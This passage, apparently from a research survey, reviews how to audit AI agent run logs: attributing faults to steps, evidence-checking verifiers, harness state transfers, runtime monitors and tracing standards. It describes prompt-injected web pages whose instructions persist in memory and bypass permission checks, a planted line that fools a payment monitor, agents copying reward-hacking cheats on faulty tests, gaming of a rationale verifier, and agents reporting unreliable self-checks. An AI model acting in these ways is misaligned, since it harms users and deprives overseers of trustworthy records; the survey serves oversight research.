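| Whole log at once | 62.0–62.5 | 14.7–17.9 | 60.9–72.8 |
| Step by step | 41.3–46.7 | 22.3–27.2 | 59.2–60.9 |
| Repeated halving | 54.9–64.1 | 31.5–37.5 | 60.9–64.7 |
| DeFA | 68.5–72.3 | 48.9–52.7 | 69.0–71.7 |

The best of four other recent methods named the exact step in 39.1% to 43.5% of runs, so DeFA's lead is substantial. But a model that simply reads the whole log gets within three steps about as often as DeFA does. That range is generous, since it can cover seven steps and many of the runs have only about ten. It may still be enough for a person who will read the surrounding steps, but a program that has to rewind the run and correct a single step needs the exact one.

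DeFA links the steps of a run to one another. A model first infers the conventions of the log, such as how a tool request pairs with its result, and ordinary code applies them to the whole run. A model then adds links wherever a later step uses earlier content. DeFA picks out suspicious steps and traces where each got its information and which later steps relied on it. Finally, a model chooses the step whose correction would most likely have made the run succeed.

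In one example, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12. Another agent used the table at step 16 to compare two top-ten lists but left out *Demon Slayer*, which was in the table. As a result, the number of shared films given at step 19 was five instead of six. DeFA correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error by following the chain from step 12 to 16 to 19.

Deng and colleagues also tested how much the links between steps matter. Using GLM-5.2, they removed only the links and their explanations from the final prompt, keeping the same candidate steps and text. Accuracy on the exact step fell from 52.7% to 40.2%, so the final model benefits from knowing how the steps depend on one another, even when it can read what each step contains. As Nian and colleagues point out, most logs record what each step did but not what it relied on.

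Links that a model infers after a run can be wrong. *ASCon* (2026) describes a trained attribution model that reads a graph of the run. Replacing the graph's original links with ones that DeepSeek-V4-Pro inferred reduced the attribution model's accuracy in identifying the faulty step by about 6% on both code and mathematics tasks, but slightly improved its accuracy in naming the responsible agent on code tasks. Dependency graphs can help, but the benefit depends on the quality of the links and on the method that uses them.

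The exact step is still hard to identify in long runs. DeFA identified it in 45.8% of Who&When runs with 11 to 32 steps, but in only 17.2% of those with 33 to 130. Changing the model doesn't seem to solve this. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) compares six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and counts an answer as correct if it is the labelled step or one of the three steps before it. The models scored between 54% and 74% on the automatically assembled teams, whose runs are short, and between 21% and 33% on the longer Magentic-One runs.

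All these scores depend on the human labels being correct. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude reread 88 of the Who&When runs in full and identify the step where the fault first entered. In 37 of them, Claude chose an earlier step than the human label. Both answers may be right, because a fault can enter before the step at which a correction would have saved the run.

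Wang and colleagues searched the text of all 184 logs and found that in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter had crashed the orchestrator. The harness then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. Most of the labels for these runs attribute the failure to an agent other than the orchestrator. None can attribute it to the harness, because each label must name an agent, so a method could match every label without detecting the crash.

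The same reading by Claude covered 95 failed runs from Who&When and a second collection. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run, long before the failure became visible. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. These figures depend on one model's judgement, but they suggest that the evidence an investigator needs is often in the log and that agents commonly overlook it.

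### Checking the log against the outcome

A verifier can overlook evidence even when the whole log is in its prompt. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) introduces Sauron, a verifier that searches the log for the evidence it needs and compares that evidence with the files and data that exist after the run.

In the main example, a user asks an agent to track the month's spending and update a savings report. The agent replies only that it has done so. One criterion for success is that the report's total for Amazon purchases matches the account data. Sauron looks up the saved total, $1,147, and the data the agent retrieved during the run, which gives $1,832.48. It proposes the claim that the two differ and cites the location of each figure. A separate part of the system retrieves the cited content again and checks the claim against it. Only verified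 claims can support a verdict, and each verdict lists its evidence.

Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 637 pairs of runs. Each pair had one run with an inserted fault and one clean version of it. They compared Sauron with two other verifiers, Autorubric and Gandalf, which received the full log. All three used GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Verifier | Faults detected | False alarms | Detection minus false alarms |
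|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 97% | 2% | 0.95 |
| Autorubric with full log | 84% | 13% | 0.71 |
| Gandalf with full log | 74% | 7% | 0.67 |

The gap was especially wide when the agent's claims didn't match the final state. Sauron scored 0.90, while Gandalf scored −0.27, meaning it raised more alarms on the clean runs than on the faulty ones. Gandalf can also inspect the final state, but it evidently didn't compare it with the agent's claims.

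Searching the log instead of reading all of it mainly reduces Sauron's cost. When Sanayei and colleagues put the whole log into Sauron's prompt, its cost tripled and its F1, a score that balances missed failures against false reports, rose by only 0.01. Access to the log matters much more for accuracy, since removing it lowered F1 by 0.15. Accepting claims without verification lowered F1 by 0.03. None of these changes fully explains Sauron's lead over Gandalf, which also differs in its prompts and procedure.

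The inserted faults came from the researchers' own templates, and all the agents were personal assistants. TRAIL, a 2025 benchmark, uses errors that occurred naturally. It contains 148 logs with 841 errors in 21 categories, and the verifier has to find the place and category of each error. The best model scored 11% when the benchmark appeared. With GPT-5.6 Sol, TRAIL's own method, which reads each log in a single pass, correctly located and categorized 22% of the errors in the 117 general question-answering logs, and Sauron did so for 44%. On the 31 software-repair logs, the figures were 4% and 10%.

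This measure doesn't penalize false reports, so it favors a verifier that reports many errors. On the question-answering logs, Sauron had a smaller lead, 0.53 to 0.46, on a measure that does penalize false reports.

AgentFlow's tools only retrieve information or compute answers, so its runs leave little behind to compare with the record. When agents edit files or send messages, however, a reader can't tell whether a reported change took effect, even from a complete list of their commands and results.

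### People reading logs

A few controlled studies have tested human readers, and one of them centered on this kind of discrepancy. *AgentStepper* (2026) presents a debugger that breaks a coding agent's run into separate events and shows the file changes after each tool call. Twelve computer science students and doctoral candidates took part in the test, half using the debugger and half using the ordinary logs.

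Participants first answered 14 questions about what an agent had done. The median score was 67% for the group using the debugger and 64% for the group using the logs. They then looked for bugs in two other agents. The debugger group found the bug in 6 of 10 attempts and the log group in 2 of 12. In one of these tasks, a tool had reported success without applying the agent's edit to the code. Users of the debugger could see that the files hadn't changed, which was very hard to discover from the logs. At least part of the improvement therefore came from extra information rather than the layout.

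*AgentGUI* (2026) reports a larger gain in answering questions about a run. Eight people used both a new viewer and an existing one. With the new viewer they answered 93% of questions correctly instead of 80%, and took 90 seconds per question instead of 145. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compares conventional logs with VibeTrace, a viewer that displays a coding agent's run as a structured sequence of steps. It reports that people using VibeTrace understood runs and diagnosed errors better, and worked more efficiently. A well-organized display clearly helps people find facts quickly, but it is less clear that it helps them judge whether the agent made a mistake.

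*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people overlooked errors when they read the usual list of an agent's steps, and long lists overwhelmed them. Summaries were shorter but could hide the errors. A new interface designed to help people find mistakes increased their confidence, especially when they were wrong. A tidy record may have the same effect, and someone who relies on it to approve an agent's work could be worse off than a reader who knows that the log is confusing.

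How much structure helps therefore depends on what the reader wants to find out. Fixed fields let a program check simple rules over thousands of runs and help people find a particular command or result without reading everything. Diagnosing a failure seems to require more than rearranging the same text. The clearest improvements came from DeFA's links between steps and AgentStepper's view of the real files.

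AgentFlow's entries have the fixed fields but no links to the earlier turns each step relied on. The record also omits the context that the planner prepares for each tool. If the harness stored that context with the numbers of the turns it came from, the record would have some of those links, and a reader could see what each step was supposed to rely on.

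## Which events are missing from the record?

AgentFlow's entries record what the modules did, but they have no field for what the harness does between one module's reply and the next. Shah and Kathrotia argue that serious failures often start there.

### What the harness moves between calls

Shah and Kathrotia divide an agent's state into four stores. The working context is the prompt and the computations the model's server has cached for it. Session history is the full log of one run. Persistent memory holds notes kept between runs. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as files, web pages or a desktop.

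The harness moves content among these stores in eight ways, and each could have its own record. A hash in the table is a short fingerprint computed from content, and it changes if the content changes.

| Transfer | What the harness does | Main fields to record |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Puts a tool result or file into the prompt | Source, trust label, hash, the call that produced it |
| Context assembly | Loads rule files, tool descriptions and saved memories | Hash of each item, reasons for admitting a memory |
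| Compaction | Replaces older turns with a shorter version | Names and user constraints before and after, pointer to the full text |
| Memory write | Saves content for later runs | Source, labels, writer |
| Consolidation | Merges saved memories | Sources, authority of each, entries replaced |
| Action | Changes the environment | Tool, arguments, inputs, approval, time |
| Rollback | Restores an earlier state | Which version of each store came back, effects that remain |
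| Delegation | Passes a task to another agent | Task, inputs, permissions, returned result |

A transfer can admit unchecked content, for example when the harness puts instructions from a web page into the prompt without marking them. It can also lose information when it rewrites content, as when a summary omits a limit the user set. And it can restore only part of an earlier state, for example when the harness brings back old files but keeps memories the agent has saved since.

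Even a complete list of what entered the prompt can mislead. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of the instruction files that developers write for coding agents, in which 84–96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness. For those rules, a log entry that the harness loaded the file shows only that the model could read them, because no code enforced them.

The published version of AgentFlow avoids several of these problems because it uses no persistent memory, compaction or rollback. A coding agent that works for hours may use all eight transfers.

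### A failure in five steps

Shah and Kathrotia trace an example failure across two sessions. The right-hand column compares each step with an ordinary log of tool calls.

| Step | What happens | What the tool-call log contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction | The call and perhaps the page's text, but no sign that the text is untrusted |
| 2 | The long page triggers compaction, which drops a user's constraint | Nothing |
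| 3 | Content from the page enters persistent memory | Nothing, unless the agent saves memories through a tool |
| 4 | In a later session, the harness loads that memory and the agent takes a prohibited action | The prohibited call, but not the memory behind it |
| 5 | The harness restores the files, while the server keeps its cached state | Nothing |

An investigator with this log would find the prohibited call in one session and the web page in another, with nothing to connect them. With transfer records, the investigator could trace the call's inputs back to the saved memory and then to the page. The compaction record would list the dropped constraint. The rollback record would show that the harness had restored the files without refreshing the cache, and leftover server state can affect later decisions.

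The chain is an illustration, and no benchmark yet tests all of it, but researchers have observed parts of it. In one study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, a web agent read a single manipulated product page, saved its hidden instructions to memory, and later recalled them on other websites, bypassing permission checks.

### How much transfer records add

To test their design, Shah and Kathrotia wrote a Python layer that intercepts all eight transfers. It gives every record the same basic format: the type and time of the transfer, who acted and under what approval, the inputs and outputs with their labels, the checks performed, and the versions of any restored stores. Each record also includes the hash of the previous one, which helps reveal later changes.

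They ran this code on 240 multi-step runs. Half were benign and included approved high-privilege actions, compactions, delegations and clean rollbacks. The other half had injected faults, with 20 runs in each of six families:

- a tool result containing hidden instructions and a false statement of its own source;
- compaction that drops a user's constraint, in some runs by paraphrasing it away;
- consolidation that gives a memory more authority than its source had;
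- a second use of one approval after a rollback;
- a rollback that leaves cached state on the server;
- a sub-agent that exceeds its permissions or passes on untrusted content.

The table gives percentages for four kinds of record. Recall is the share of faulty runs detected.

| Record | Recall | Benign runs flagged | Exact faulty step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7 | 0.0 | 16.7 |
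| Standard lifecycle traces | 23.3 | 35.0 | 10.8 |
| Transfer records, deterministic checks | 91.7 | 0.0 | 91.7 |
| Transfer records, full schema | 98.3 | 0.0 | 98.3 |

The tool-call log was enough to detect 20 of the 120 faulty runs. AgentFlow's record would probably detect about as many, since sub-goals and verdicts don't show where a memory came from or how often the agent has used an approval.

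Using the lifecycle traces, which follow the OpenTelemetry standard, the checker correctly flagged 28 faulty runs but also raised false alarms on 42 benign ones. The traces contain no lasting record of approvals, so the checker flagged high-privilege actions that a user had approved. These false alarms depend partly on the checker, since one that used Nian and colleagues' third outcome, "undecidable", could have reported the missing field instead.

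Deterministic checks compare hashes, names and permissions without calling a model. They missed only ten runs, in which compaction lost a constraint through paraphrasing but kept every name the code could match. The full schema also uses a model to assess whether each constraint survived, and it missed two runs.

Shah and Kathrotia also removed groups of fields from the full schema. The share of faulty steps found fell from 98.3% to 48.3% without the links between inputs and outputs, to 65.0% without approvals and cache identifiers, and to 83.3% without the comparisons of text before and after a rewrite. These losses amount to 60, 40 and 18 runs, which add up to the 118 solved with the full schema, so each fault seems to depend on a single group of fields. This isn't surprising, since the same two people designed the faults and the fields.

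The deterministic code added little delay over 20,000 transfers, with a median of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds for seven of the eight transfer types and 81.6 for compaction. Records averaged 524 bytes, so a thousand transfers take up about half a megabyte. But the records hold mostly hashes and pointers, and the full text must be stored elsewhere. For agents that work from screenshots, a thousand transfers can require gigabytes. The timing excludes the model call that checks constraints, and Shah and Kathrotia have not measured that call's overhead or how well it works on real failures.

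The experiment included no live workloads, and it couldn't use existing collections such as Who&When and TRAIL because their logs don't contain the transfers. It shows that these fields are sufficient to find these faults, but it doesn't estimate how common such faults are. An agent could also still act through a channel that the harness doesn't log.

### Missing approvals and times

Logs that other people recorded give more independent evidence. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, replayed the published runs of three safety benchmarks through MonPoly, a program that checks logs against formal rules about the order and timing of events. They ran no agents themselves. Their five general rules require an earlier approval for deleting something, disabling a protection, paying money, sending data out, or changing a device or setting.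 The rule for deletion is:

```
always, for every a:
    destructive(a)  →  at some earlier point, approved(a)
```

AgentDojo is a benchmark of attacks hidden in emails and other content that an agent reads. In it, the rules fired on 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o (70.1%) and on 36 of 123 benign runs (29.3%). The rules also caught 71.8% of the 483 attacks in STAC, each of which combines calls that look harmless alone.

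However, none of the 6,899 AgentDojo logs contains an approval, so the rule's approval condition is never met and the rule fires on every deletion. Kekatos and colleagues note that a list of risky keywords would give the same verdicts. On the banking tasks, all five rules together caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also fired on 79.2% of benign runs, because honest users ask for payments too. With that many false alarms, the rules can be used to select runs for a person to review, but not sensibly to block actions.

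Approvals appear in six of the STAC logs and in two of 571 logs from the third benchmark, R-Judge. Even these may not be real approvals, because Kekatos and colleagues identify them by words in the tool's name. In one STAC run the agent called `search_db`, `read`, `confirm_for_deletion` and `delete`. The monitor counted the third call as an approval and let the deletion pass, although a tool's name doesn't show that a person confirmed anything. An early version of the word list included "ack", which also matched the names of Slack tools.

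The three benchmarks record the order of events but not the times at which they happened, so a rule that consent must be less than 24 hours old cannot be checked on any of them. On logs that Kekatos and colleagues wrote to test this rule, MonPoly accepted an export made 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export at 48 hours.

An approval field would not have helped with AgentDojo, where the user sends only one message, at the start of each run, and never gets the chance to approve a proposed action. In τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail tasks, the agent must ask before changing anything. Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 τ-bench runs and found that the user gave explicit permission before the change in 52.5% of them. None of the benchmark's 26 tools records this permission, so it exists only as a sentence in the conversation. A record like AgentFlow's, which has fields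 for tool calls and their results but not for user replies, would omit it.

These benchmarks measure attacks and task success, and their designers had no reason to log for an audit. Production systems may do better, but researchers who want to test rules about approvals and timing have little suitable data. Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for future logs: timestamp, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval, session, state before, state after, and trust domain. AgentFlow's sample entry clearly supplies the tool and the action, and a program might extract an object or recipient from the command. According to Kekatos and colleagues, the other values are available to the harness when it runs a tool, so recording them should take little extra work.

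### A planted line

A useful record must also show where a value came from. Kekatos and colleagues describe two banking runs with identical lists of tools used. Both read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money. The honest run sends it to a supplier who appears in the transaction history, while the attack sends it to an account number that appears only in the text of an email.

A more precise rule fires only if the payee has never appeared in the account data. Compared with the general payment rule alone, it reduced firing on benign banking runs from 44.0% to 24.0%, but it also reduced detection of successful attacks from 79.2% to 70.0%. The benign rates come from only 25 GPT-4o runs, but across 700 benign banking runs pooled from all the tested models, the precise rule also removed 75 false alarms and added none.

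Kekatos and colleagues then attacked their own rule by inserting one line that named the attacker's account in the format of an account record. The monitor accepted any text in that format as account data, so the line changed the verdict to "known payee" in 94.0% of the 403 banking runs that the rule had flagged. A similar line defeated a rule about email recipients in 99.0% of 203 runs.

The fix was to accept a payee as known only if the name came in reply to a lookup the agent had made. After that, none of the planted lines worked, and detection and false alarms stayed the same. On logs without a planted line, the two versions of the rule give identical verdicts, so a developer who tested only on ordinary runs wouldn't notice that the original was unsafe. The fix doesn't protect against an attacker who can forge the lookup or control the tool that answers it.

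AgentFlow's format already stores each command and its result in the same entry, which would help against text that merely imitates a tool result. It wouldn't help against a malicious web page that a tool call actually returned. For that, the entry would also need a label for how far to trust the source, as in Shah and Kathrotia's observation records.

### What standard traces contain

Many companies log agents with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software. Its basic unit is the span, which *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) defines as one timed step of a trace. Each agent invocation, model call and tool call becomes a span, so developers can examine agents with the tools they use for other programs. In the system the paper describes, five agents each write their own log, and a developer has to join the logs to follow one request across agents.

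OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sorts the possible fields by how strongly it requires them. For the invocation of an agent, the main ones are:

| Requirement | Fields |
|---|---|
| Always | Operation, model provider |
| When applicable or available | Type of error, agent's name and version, conversation identifier, requested model |
| Recommended | Token counts, sampling settings, the model that replied, reason for stopping |
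| Opt-in | Messages in the prompt, model's output, system instructions, tool definitions |

By default, a trace that follows OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* shows which model ran, for how long and with how many tokens, but not its inputs or outputs. Developers must opt in to record those, because prompts often contain personal data. The query text and retrieved documents from searches are also opt-in, and each document's entry needs only an identifier and a relevance score.

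A default trace and AgentFlow's record complement each other. The trace has times, model names and error types, which AgentFlow's sample entry lacks, but it leaves out the text of the command, result and verdict, which the sample entry includes.

The conventions are still changing. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that they moved to their own repository in June 2026 and had no official release by 21 August. They now cover planning, workflow and memory operations, and include an event for an evaluator's score and explanation, which could hold a verdict like AgentFlow's. But a trace contains these records only if the agent's software emits them.

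Memory spans would partly cover step 3 of the failure chain. *Memory*, documentation for the monitoring product Latitude, lists their fields as the operation, the store, the record, the number of records, the search query and the content, with no field for the content's source. Latitude does link every change to the session that made it, so a developer could find the right run but would have to read through it to find the malicious page.

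Shah and Kathrotia list further omissions from current tracing formats: trust labels, comparisons before and after compaction, the sources of consolidated memories, counts of how often an agent has used an approval, and links between restored files and the server's cache. Some commercial formats record slightly more than the basic spans. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026) quotes OpenAI's documentation for its agent toolkit, which also mentions guardrails (automatic checks on inputs and outputs) and handoffs between agents. Developers could add the missing fields, since OpenTelemetry can carry Shah and Kathrotia's records as spans. But there is no shared format for these records, so each company's auditors would need their own tools.

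Newer research recorders cover some of these gaps. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) describes one that logs each search of an agent's memory, the results, and where in the prompt the harness inserted the text. An investigator can then tell which stored memories the model received. *LMLineage* (2026) describes software that traces output back to its sources. In a demonstration, a user selected a sentence from an agent that had run a destructive command, and the software traced the sentence to a fragment of a poisoned web page. It can also attribute a sentence to several sources, for example 66% to a tool result and 34% to the model itself.

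### Gaps inside an entry

Even when a tool call is recorded, its entry can omit part of what happened. When AgentFlow reads a web page, for example, the Result field receives only a model's summary of selected chunks. Suppose the page correctly dates the launch of Sputnik 2 to 3 November, but the summary says 3 December. A reader of the record would see a plausible result from a named tool and could not tell whether the website or the summarizer had made the mistake. Reopening the page might not settle this, because the page may have changed.

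A hash of the result would not help here, because the harness would be hashing the summary. The tool itself would have to save the original text, along with the chunks it chose and the summarizing model's prompt. The same applies to AgentFlow's search tool.

Retries can disappear in a similar way. Suppose an email service sends a message but its confirmation never arrives, so the harness tries again. The recipient gets two emails, but a record with one entry per turn might show only one successful call. Retries can also exceed a user's permission. Shah and Kathrotia's format counts how many times an approval is used because, in research they cite, agents that retried a step or resumed after a crash could use one approval several times.

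Blocked attempts are easier to lose, since a call that never ran has no result to store. When AgentFlow's planner failed to name a valid tool, the harness still wrote entries without a command or result, so a reader can tell that those turns took place. A policy check that stops a call before the harness writes its entry could leave no record, as in the blocked-email example from Nian and colleagues.

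*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) avoids this by storing the action the model proposed separately from the action the system carried out. Between the two, it records the verdict of each policy check and any human approval, with the approver's identity, the time and the exact request the person saw. A blocked call then leaves a proposal and a refusal, with no execution. The format excludes the model's reasoning, partly because providers may forbid customers from logging it.

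A reader who finds no approval in a record can't always tell whether nobody asked for one or the harness failed to log it. Nian and colleagues treat this as an open problem and suggest explicitly marking the beginning and end of each phase. If the harness wrote one entry when it asked a person for approval and another when the answer came, an unanswered request would at least be visible.

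## Can the model-written goals and verdicts in the record be believed?

A record that covers every event can still contain false statements. In AgentFlow's entries, code records the commands and results, while models write the sub-goals and verdicts, so a reader has different grounds for trusting the two kinds of field.

### Who writes each field

| Field | Source of the words | What a reader can rely on |
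|---|---|---|
| Sub-goal | Planner | The planner wrote this sentence |
| Tool name | Planner | The planner named this tool |
| Command | Executor | The harness ran this line |
| Result | Tool, often with a model inside it | The tool returned this text |
| Verdict | Verifier | The verifier wrote this judgement, and the loop continued or stopped accordingly |

A model writes the command too, but the harness runs the same line that it stores, so the recorded command is always the one that ran. A sub-goal can differ from what the code does. In the failed Game of 24 run, the planner's sub-goal was to test all combinations of the numbers, but the code tested only one.

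The Result field is less uniform because some of the tools are models. A result of 30 could be a calculation from Python Coder or a model's answer from Base Generator, which may be "hallucinated or incorrect" according to AgentFlow's description of the tool. A reader has to check the tool's name to know which it is.

A STOP verdict reliably shows why the loop ended, because the harness acts on that word. It is much weaker evidence that the answer was complete or correct.

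### What "explicit" means

Li and colleagues contrast AgentFlow's memory with the "latent thoughts behind trajectories" and say that an explicit record ensures transparency. "Latent" here refers to the nonverbal computation inside a model that produces its words. The memory is explicit, since anyone can read it, but it is a record of the reasoning only if it also contains the considerations that led the planner to its choice.

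The planner's justification for its choice of tool is the only text that is supposed to contain its reasons, and the harness doesn't store it. Storing it would be easy and sometimes useful. If the planner had picked Wikipedia Search "because it can do arithmetic", a reader would know what had gone wrong. A sensible explanation would be weaker evidence, because a model can write a good reason for a choice it would have made anyway.

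Experiments on single models show that a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. Researchers usually slip a cue into the prompt, such as a hint at the answer, then check whether the answer changes and whether the reasoning mentions the cue. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) summarizes two of these studies. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that a model's written reasoning can justify an answer that came from a cue it never mentions. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models, which write out long deliberations before answering, only sometimes mentioned the hints that had influenced their answers.

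### Editing the record to test it

The same idea works on a shared record. In a counterfactual test, an investigator changes a stated reason or a stored entry, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the next action changes. AgentFlow is well suited to this because the planner's entire input consists of the query, the toolset and the memory:

```
original:  aᵗ ~ π(aᵗ | q, K, Mᵗ)
edited:    aᵗ ~ π(aᵗ | q, K, M*)      M* = Mᵗ with one entry changed
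```

Since the planner samples its actions at random, one run with each version of the memory is not enough. Suppose the planner picks Python Coder in 18 of 20 samples with the original memory. If it still does so in 17 of 20 after someone deletes the last verdict, that verdict probably had little influence. If the number drops to 4, the planner was relying on it. In Kraishan's experiments, two undisturbed runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time.

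A similar test would work for the discarded explanation. The planner writes it before naming a tool, so an investigator could replace it with an argument for a different tool and let the planner continue from there. If the planner still named the original tool, the explanation did not determine the choice. Li and colleagues report neither test.

If editing an entry doesn't change the planner's behavior, another entry may contain the same information. If the behavior does change, the planner used the entry, but any explanation it generates for doing so may be wrong.

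*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) in effect reports a large counterfactual test of record entries. The agents solved programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code that recognizes a test's input and returns the expected output. An agent could act honestly by submitting a correct program or reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by making the faulty test pass. This cheating is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

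Agents could open a file listing their teammates' code from the previous round, with each submission labelled accepted or rejected. Vaid put the same real cheat in the file as an accepted submission and changed one feature at a time. The table gives the share of agents, all running gpt-5.6-luna, that cheated.

| Change to the record | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Add a line that an audit reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
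| Remove the sentence explaining when code is accepted | 96% | 81% |
| Remove the labels | 96% | 88% |
| Add a note that the test is faulty | 95% | 81% |

The agents were using the record's verdicts, since small changes to their wording changed what the agents did. With gpt-4.1, an older model, the note about the faulty test cut cheating from 86% to 44%.

The agents' written reasoning was partly accurate. They often cited the earlier acceptance as their reason for copying the cheat, and the edits confirm that acceptance mattered. But most agents still copied a cheat labelled as rejected, so acceptance can't have been the only reason. Vaid suggests that the record also gave them a method, because the cheat was the only code they had seen pass the test. A reader who relied on the agents' explanations would have underestimated how many would cheat without approval.

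Vaid also looked for a sign of this inside a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, with a probe, which is a simple detector trained on the model's internal activity. On a scale from 0 (an agent working alone) to 1 (an agent told that cheating was allowed), agents that saw the accepted cheat scored 0.49, and those that saw the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. The difference is in the same direction as the behavior, but the uncertainty ranges overlap.

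Agents can also fail to use an entry that is in their input. Wang and colleagues found 68 failed runs whose logs held evidence against the error. In 41 of them, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on as before. In one of these, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. An entry's presence in the planner's prompt therefore doesn't show that it affected the plan.

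### What happens when someone scores the reasons

A developer might go further and reward agents for giving reasons that pass a counterfactual test. Lee, Kim and Park (2026) studied what could go wrong with this in *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* Their agent designs machine-learning systems for tasks such as credit scoring. It chooses which data features to use, the type of model and its settings, and gives reasons for these choices.

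To test a reason, code builds a version of the design that contradicts it. If the agent says that a feature is important, for example, the code removes the feature and retrains the model. The score, called the Rationale Consistency Score (RCS), is the average loss of accuracy over all the claims:

```
RCS = average over claims C of  max(0, Q(P) − Q(P without C))

P = the agent's design
Q = its accuracy
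```

On five of the six tasks, between 38% and 54% of the tested reasons made a measurable difference when the agent had no way to check them in advance. The others may still be sincere, because a feature can be informative and yet dispensable if another feature carries the same information. The test also alters the finished design without rerunning the agent's decision, so it measures whether a reason is true of the design but not whether it influenced the agent's choice.

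Lee and colleagues describe four ways in which such a verifier can fail, and tested their own for each of them:

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | The verifier has no usable measurement and returns a minimum score instead | 0% to 9.3% of cases, depending on the task |
| Untested | The score has too little weight to influence the agent, so a lack of gaming proves nothing | True of their original system |
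| Claim minimization | The agent makes fewer, safer claims to raise its average | Agents did it when told to, but didn't discover it |
| Oracle exploitation | The agent checks its claims in advance and keeps those that pass | Signs of it on four of six tasks |

Lee and colleagues detect an untested verifier by dividing the RCS's average contribution to the agent's objective by the spread in accuracy between designs. This ratio was between 0.007 and 0.089 in the original system, so the agent could gain little from a high RCS and had almost no reason to cheat.

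Claim minimization works because the score is an average over claims. Suppose an agent makes eight claims and only two matter, each with an accuracy loss of 0.04. The average is 0.01. If the agent drops the other six claims, the average rises to 0.04, although the design is the same and the explanation contains less. Agents cut the number of claims by 18% to 35% on four tasks when instructed to make fewer, but not otherwise, even when the score had a large weight. However, the feedback never told them how many claims they had made, and they had at most 38 attempts, so they had little chance to discover that fewer claims would raise the score.

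Advance access to the test had the most worrying effect. On the credit-scoring task, the share of claims that passed rose from 40% to 50%, while the RCS on data the agent had not seen fell from 0.034 to 0.016. A developer who watched only the pass rate would have seen an improvement. The result is preliminary because the study used only one language model, and a scoring rule that caps the results of small designs may explain part of the fall.

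AgentFlow's explanations are under no such pressure now because no one scores them. If a developer started storing and rewarding them, they might become less informative as their scores improved.

### How often verdicts are wrong

In AgentFlow, a mistaken STOP verdict immediately ends the run. The best evidence on how reliable such verdicts are comes from agents that check their own work on the command line. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten such agents on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of tasks such as writing a script that waits for a database to start.

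To check the agent's verdict on its own work, Luo and colleagues needed to know whether the work was correct when the agent checked it. The final result alone can't show this, so they used language models to find the earliest point in each run at which the agent had a complete solution. Code then replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the official tests.

| Question | Average over ten agents |
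|---|---|
| Did the agent check its solution? | 99.5% |
| If the solution was wrong, did the check reveal an error? | 61.4% |
| If the check revealed an error, was the solution really wrong? | 92.7% |
| If the check found no error, was the solution really correct? | 51.5% |
| If the agent detected a real error, did it end with a correct solution? | 49.4% |

So a report of an error is strong evidence, while a report of no error is right only slightly more than half the time. This is true even though the agents passed 90.3% of correct solutions, because most first solutions were probably wrong. If 30 of 100 solutions are correct, the agent passes 27 of those. It detects about 43 of the 70 wrong ones and passes the other 27, so half of the solutions it passes are wrong. A pass would be more reliable from an agent with better first attempts, even if its checking skill were the same.

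Checking was still worthwhile, since accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between the first complete solution and the final one. The agents differed most in how often they repaired the errors they found, from 23.7% to 75.7% of the time. These figures come from a single harness and depend on language models having identified the right points in each run.

AgentFlow's verifier is probably in a weaker position than these agents, because they could run tests and inspect files, while it can only read. It can suggest another tool, but the planner has to call it. Luo and colleagues found that training can make agents better at checking and repair. They had a stronger model check and repair a smaller model's solutions, then trained the smaller model on those checks and repairs. This raised success on TerminalBench by 9.7 to 16.9 points over the untrained models, and by 4.5 to 8.6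 points over training on the stronger model's complete runs. Models seem to learn more about checking from mistakes like their own.

### Errors that look like ordinary results

Whether a verifier catches an error depends as much on the type of error as on the verifier's skill. In a study by Kraishan, cited by Wang and colleagues, agents noticed explicit tool errors in 91% of trials and plausible wrong values in 59%. Kraishan placed code between the agents and their tools to insert one fault into each run, on tasks such as booking travel, trading and managing files.

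Some faults produced an error message, for example because a tool timed out or had disappeared. Others made the tool return a value of the right type with the wrong content, such as a number off by 20% to 60% or a list missing one item. A language model that wasn't told whether there had been a fault then judged whether the agent's next message treated the result as a problem.

Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message and 58.8% of trials with a wrong value. The second figure overstates how well they detected wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the tool had worked correctly. Error messages raised the reporting rate about 65 percentage points above that baseline, while wrong values raised it by only 32. Instructing agents to check every result made no difference.

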